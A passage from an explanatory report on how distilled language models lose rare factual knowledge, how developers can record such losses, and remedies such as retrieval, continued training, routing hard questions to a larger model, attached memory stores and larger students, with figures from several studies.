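| Intended use | Free general assistant without web search |
| Main score | 76 per cent on exam-style maths problems before feedback tuning, against the teacher's 80 |
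| Other abilities that matter | Recall of rare facts, declining when unsure, sensible refusals |
| Steps taken to keep them | Matched the teacher's probabilities in mid-training; nothing specific for rare facts or declining |
| Difficult test cases | Closed-book questions on rare subjects, asked with and without permission to decline |
| Losses found or not measured | Rare facts: 40 per cent correct for the teacher, 4 for the tuned student. Wrong answers on rare subjects rose from 48 to 86 per cent during feedback tuning. Refusals and robustness not measured |
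| Losses accepted | About 25 of the 36 points lost on rare facts, which a same-size baseline also lost. The 8 points lost in feedback tuning and the extra wrong answers are not acceptable |
| What users should infer | Check any name, date or code from a specialised subject |

The 25 points in the seventh row come from the same-size baseline, which Wang's template does not require. Without that baseline, the statement would record a 36-point loss and lead readers to attribute all of it to distillation. The remaining 3 points are the difference between the baseline and the untuned student, and 900 questions are too few to confirm a difference that small.

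### Objections

Testing costs money, and no developer can test everything. Wang argues that the effort should depend on the use, so a narrow tool with little potential for harm may need only a few lines. Tests of factual recall, at least, are cheap to run. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about 500 dollars per frontier model, and they generated and filtered most of the questions automatically. Specialised questions cost more because someone has to know the right answers. Some abilities are harder to test because they lack a good measure, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The accurate entry for those may be "not measured".

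Many developers distil from commercial teachers whose parameters and probabilities they cannot see. Most of the tests above need only the teacher's answers, and asking a question repeatedly gives a rough estimate of the teacher's confidence. But the comparison may be hard to repeat. As *FlagEval Findings Report* notes, services such as GPT-5 can route requests among several models, so the teacher's behaviour may vary for reasons unrelated to the question. The developer still controls the baseline and both versions of the student, and so can fully measure the effects of distillation and feedback tuning.

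Some teacher behaviour is also not worth keeping. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports an experiment on multiple-choice maths problems in which the teacher's confidence averaged 74.5 per cent, but only 44.7 per cent of its answers were right. A student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities had 48 per cent confidence and 26.6 per cent accuracy. Another student learned instead from the probabilities of a probe, a small network trained to predict the right answer from the teacher's internal signals. This student was better calibrated and slightly more accurate, with 35.5 per cent confidence and 29.4 per cent accuracy.

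A measure that counts every difference from the teacher as a loss would wrongly penalise that improvement. Wang recognises this and asks authors to separate harmful losses from intended corrections. Where a question has a right answer, checking both models against it is simpler. That works for calibration and recall but not for refusals, because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

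A developer writing a Distillation Loss Statement also chooses the abilities, the tests and the losses to accept, and Wang deliberately sets no thresholds, so the developer could list only the abilities that survived. Wang's evidence that papers neglect losses is limited too, because the 50 works in the accompanying checklist are a selection and can't show how often distillation papers omit losses. Even so, a row for unmeasured losses makes omissions easier for a reviewer to spot than a single score does.

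## Keeping or restoring niche knowledge

If tests show that the student lacks facts it needs, a developer can give it documents to read, train it further on the field, pass hard questions to the large model, attach a separate store of knowledge or choose a bigger student. Better distillation and training the student to be more cautious cannot fully solve the problem. Switch Distillation recovered only a little of the recall lost in ordinary distillation, and training a student to say "I don't know" prevents false answers but adds no facts.

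### Retrieval

Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The developer first cuts the documents into passages of perhaps 100 words and builds an index. A word-based index ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to unusual words. A dense index uses a small neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question, the search program places the best-matching passages in front of it. The developer can correct a fact by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

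*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that adding Wikipedia text to a question helps most on obscure subjects. It introduced PopQA, 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects but hardly better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15 per cent, a 20-billion one 16 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-3 19 per cent. A 2.7-billion-parameter model beat unaided GPT-3 on the same questions when each came with one Wikipedia paragraph.

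Retrieval also spoiled some answers. Over the whole of PopQA, GPT-3's results were:

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong alone, right with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right alone, wrong with the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without it | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent. But on 10 per cent of all questions, GPT-3 gave a wrong answer where it had been right without retrieval, mostly when the search had fetched the wrong paragraph. Mallen and colleagues then used retrieval only for questions about subjects below a popularity threshold. GPT-3's best score with this rule was 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points above any method without it. Small models gained little from the rule because they needed retrieval for almost every question.

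A famous subject can have obscure details, so *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) decides whether to retrieve information based on how common both the subject and the kind of fact are. It reports improvements of up to 10.1 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how well small models use the passages they receive. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and separated the questions each one could answer unaided from the rest. For Qwen2.5 7B, the percentages of correct answers were:

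| What the model received | Questions it got right alone | Questions it got wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100 | 0 |
| Passages from a dense search | 48.8 | 8.0 |
| A passage containing the answer | 58.4 | 14.6 |

The model could answer only 18.5 per cent of the questions without search. Search let it answer 8.0 per cent of the rest but made it miss 51.2 per cent of those it could already answer, so its accuracy fell by about 3 points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2). Even a passage that was certain to contain the answer raised accuracy by only about 4 points.

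These figures probably understate what a small model can do. The collection covered about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, so the dense search put an answer among its top five passages for only 16 per cent of questions. The "certain" passage only had to contain the words of the answer, perhaps in an unrelated sentence. The marking was also strict, rejecting a reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" because the expected answer was "1889". Pandey estimates that accepting such replies would raise the 14.6 per cent figure to about 21 per cent.

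*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports a much better result for the same 7-billion-parameter model, though on a different task. The model answered 89 per cent of a set of Natural Questions correctly when the answer was somewhere in 4,000 tokens of passages, and making four-fifths of the passages misleading lowered the score by only 5 points. Misleading passages did more harm when the model had more to read. With 128,000 tokens, it scored 87.0 per cent when the other passages were easy to dismiss, 72.5 per cent when a tenth of them were misleading and 62.5 per cent when four-fifths were, so the first tenth caused more than half of the drop. A developer therefore does better to supply a few good passages than many doubtful ones.

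Irrelevant documents can mislead large models too. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tested models on the founding years of public companies. In the three groups of questions with the lowest accuracy, irrelevant text turned 30 to 47 per cent of Llama 8B's right answers into wrong ones, and 38 to 45 per cent of Llama 70B's. The effect depends heavily on the test. In *NanoKnow* (2026), one irrelevant passage lowered a small model's score on Natural Questions by only 3.2 points.

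Training can make a model less vulnerable to irrelevant documents. Such documents lowered the factual scores of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) by 30 to 40 per cent, but by only 10 per cent after training on questions paired with irrelevant text. A developer can train a student model the same way, by including examples in which the documents don't contain the answer.

Rare names are hard for the search program too. *RPDR* (2026) describes dense indexes that match the common part of a name, such as "John", and miss the rare part. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, word matching did better than dense search on the least popular subjects, although it did worse overall. A parts supplier whose customers type exact codes therefore has reason to use both methods. Retrieval also slows answers because the model has more text to process. One added paragraph almost doubled the time per question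 for a 6-billion-parameter model.

### Continued training on a field's documents

A developer can continue training the student on documents with next-token prediction instead of fetching them for each question. The student then stores the facts in its parameters. One pass is seldom enough, because training on other text can undo what the student learned from seeing a rare fact once.

Repeating the same sentence in the training data is not enough, since a model can learn the wording without the fact and has trouble with questions that reverse the order of the text. Rewriting the news of Michio Sugeno's award as a list entry, a short news item and a question with its answer trains the student to recall the award from his name and his name from the award.

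The rewritten facts add little training text. Ten thousand facts, each in 100 versions of 50 tokens, make 50 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 60 billion that He and colleagues used in mid-training. A larger model can write the versions, but someone should check them against the documents, because the student will learn a repeated mistake as thoroughly as a repeated fact.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its own company documents, which the model had never seen. It then asked questions about the documents and ran a standard test of following instructions:

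| Training | Company questions correct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70 per cent documents, 30 per cent chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last step was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were unrelated to the company. This step restored most of the lost behaviour and raised the score on company questions, perhaps because the student had stored some facts that it could not yet use in its answers. Even the best version got 57 per cent of the questions wrong, so training on documents is a poor substitute for looking things up when exact answers matter. The company did not test whether more repetition or varied phrasing would have helped.

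Teaching a model facts about a small field can make it lose others, though rarely because it runs out of room. Ten thousand facts of 30 bits each need 300,000 bits, while an 8-billion-parameter student should hold hundreds of millions of bits even on a pessimistic estimate. The more likely cause is interference between similar facts, which Kaplan and colleagues observed with invented place names. A student trained on one manufacturer's part codes would be most likely to lose other manufacturers' codes, so the developer should test neighbouring subjects before and after training. A very large collection of new facts can also take up so much of the training text that other facts appear too rarely for the model to keep them.

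If only a few facts are wrong, the developer can edit them directly. The methods ROME and MEMIT find the parameters most responsible for a fact and calculate a change to them. Badhe and colleagues warn that edits can damage facts about related subjects, and that a long series of edits eventually makes the model unusable.

### Passing hard questions to the large model

A developer who still runs the teacher can let the student answer most questions and send the rest on. Suppose that the small model costs a tenth as much per question as the large one, tries every question first and passes on 15 per cent. The average cost, as a share of using the large model throughout, is

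0.10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25

or 25 per cent. The method for choosing which questions to pass on can change this a good deal:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | | 100% |
| Small model first, 15 per cent passed on | 10 + 15 | 25% |
| A separate, very cheap program sorts questions beforehand | 0.85 × 10 + 15 | 23.5% |
| Small model answers five times and passes on 15 per cent | 5 × 10 + 15 | 65% |

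The saving is worthwhile only if the student passes on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the large model could correct 60 per cent of those errors without making any right answers wrong. If the student passes on 150 questions and would have got 100 of them wrong, the number of errors falls from 200 to 140. If it picks 150 questions at random, at the same cost, only about 30 are errors, and the number falls to about 182.

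Models have the most trouble recognising that they don't know a fact when the fact is niche. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models' error rates rise steadily as subjects become less popular, while their confidence does not fall in proportion. Comparing several answers to the same question helps in some cases. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) sampled five answers to each question. It concludes that a student that is wrong all five times lacks a fact, while one that is sometimes right has what it needs but switches between options.

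That test requires the right answer, which a deployed system doesn't have. The system can check only whether the five answers agree, and a student can be consistently wrong. In the same study, every student failed a question about toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the bowel, on every attempt, choosing one of two tests that doctors are warned against using. A student that repeated one of those answers five times would look certain and keep the question.

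On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 nano declined to answer far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a system that sends the large model only the questions the small one declines would miss far more of Flash-Lite's errors. The developer can also use a signal from outside the model, such as the page views that Mallen and colleagues used, and send questions about subjects whose pages get few views straight to the large model.

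How readily to pass on a question depends on the price of a mistake. The large model is worth its cost when

(student's chance of error − large model's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the large model's answer

If an answer from the large model costs 1 penny and an error costs £1, the small model should refer any question that the large model is more than 1 percentage point more likely to get right. If an error costs £100, the threshold falls to 0.01 percentage points, and the small model will rarely be worth using.

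This remedy can restore only what the large model has kept, so the developer may need to give the large model documents as well.

### Separate stores of rare knowledge

Several research groups have built small models with a separate store of knowledge attached, which leaves the fastest memory free for general skills. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's design, which stores parameters. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups, split each into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536. They then assigned blocks of parameters to the groups. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds its block to the small model, without loading the rest of the store. Each block trains only on related documents, so updates from unrelated text cannot erase what it holds.

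A 160-million-parameter model that fetched another 18 million parameters from a store of 4.6 billion scored 40.3 per cent on seven tests of specific knowledge, up from 34.1 without the store. An ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 40.9. The largest gain was on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements, where using a store raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 83 per cent. That group has only about 24 elements, so the result illustrates the method working but doesn't measure its effect on rare facts in general.

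Pouransari and colleagues found that when a model fetched the wrong block, its accuracy was about the same as with no store, or better, so the error did less harm than fetching the wrong document does. They also added stores to already trained models without changing the models themselves, which raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on specific knowledge from 46.6 to 50.5 per cent. This took 1.1 trillion tokens of training, about 18 times as many as He and colleagues' mid-training, which is a lot of training to repair a single student model.

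DeepSeek's design, Engram, is a table of short phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a model normally spends several layers of computation to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. With Engram, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored list of numbers, and a gate reduces the influence of entries that don't fit the context. A table of 100 billion parameters can sit in ordinary computer memory and slow the model by less than 3 per cent.

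The Engram table did little for obscure facts. Replacing some of a 27-billion-parameter model's experts with a table of the same size raised TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent but PopQA only from 19.2 to 19.4. A table more than three times as large brought PopQA to 21.2. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fills such a table by running an existing model once over frequent phrases and storing its internal signals. The result outperformed both Engram and a model with experts alone. Because the method selects frequent phrases, it may miss the rare names that a student is most likely to have lost.

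Models also have trouble combining facts stored in lookup tables. In *User as Engram* (2026), a model recalled 99.2 per cent of the facts inserted into its table when asked directly, but succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time when it had to use one fact to find another.

The biggest gains on obscure subjects come from letting the model look things up in a store of text. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) does not penalise the model during training for getting looked-up facts wrong, so it learns to consult a database instead of memorising them. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improves the search. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the program uses the model's internal signals at that point to find a short piece of text and insert it.

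On PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, a 360-million-parameter model of this kind scored 46.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 for an ordinary model trained on the same Wikipedia text. On SimpleQA Verified the scores were 21.2 and 0.3. Nearly all the gain came from the store, since the model scored only 13.5 and 0.7 with it switched off. Most of the model's PopQA errors came from fetching the wrong text. It also sometimes failed to search when it should have, and forcing it to search raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Both tests favour the method because the store was filled from Wikipedia, which covers most of the answers.

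Feedback tuning may stop the model's searches from matching the index, because the index consists of the model's own internal signals, which further training changes. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update an index after fine-tuning. Rebuilding it requires running the tuned model over the whole collection again, and their larger store has 2.2 billion entries.

### Choosing a larger student

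A larger student can recall more without a search program, index or network connection. On the line Li fitted to released models, doubling a student from 8 to 16 billion parameters adds about 5 points to recall overall and about 9 on the middle tiers. It also doubles the memory the student needs, from 16 to 32 gigabytes.

A mixture-of-experts student can have more parameters without needing much more computation per token. Cheng and colleagues compared a conventional model with 4.1 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion that used 4.1 billion of them for each token. The larger model scored 48.8 per cent on TriviaQA, against 33.0 for the smaller one, and 58.4 per cent on school maths problems, against 35.5. The gain on PopQA was smaller, from 15.1 to 19.2 per cent. The larger model still needs more than six times as much memory, and Badhe and colleagues note that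 mixture-of-experts models can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained.

Making a model larger and giving it a store of text help with different kinds of factual questions. Feldman and colleagues report that an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 45.1 per cent on TriviaQA, while their best 360-million-parameter model, which had a text store, scored 36.9 per cent. On the obscure questions in PopQA, the small model with a store scored 50.6 per cent and the ordinary model 24.0 per cent. The ordinary model had also trained on far more text, so its lead on TriviaQA doesn't come from size alone.

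### Which remedy suits which use

None of these studies compared all the remedies on one distilled student, so the recommendations below combine separate results and need testing on the developer's own questions.

| Setting | Main remedy | Useful addition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow field with good documents | Retrieval from those documents, using both word matching and dense search | Continued training, if the student misunderstands the field's vocabulary | Misleading or out-of-date passages |
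| A broad audience with unpredictable questions | Passing hard questions to the large model | Retrieval for subjects that few people look up | Confident errors that the student never passes on |
| A device with no connection | The largest student the device can run | Documents or a store of parameters on the device's disk, and training to decline | Questions that neither the student nor the disk can answer |
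| A setting where wrong answers are costly | Retrieval from checked documents, with the passage shown to the user | The large model or a specialist for questions the documents don't settle | A cited passage that doesn't support the answer |

Pouransari and colleagues directly compared two kinds of store that a device with no connection could use. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 per cent on specific knowledge alone, 49.2 with passages from a 21-gigabyte copy of Wikipedia and 52.4 with a 42-gigabyte store of parameters. Fetching passages raised the computation per question by 70 per cent and fetching parameters by 10 per cent, a difference that matters on a battery-powered device. The models had not been trained as assistants, so they were probably worse at using passages than a finished student model would be. The Wikipedia copy is also much easier to correct, since its owner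 can replace an article without retraining anything.
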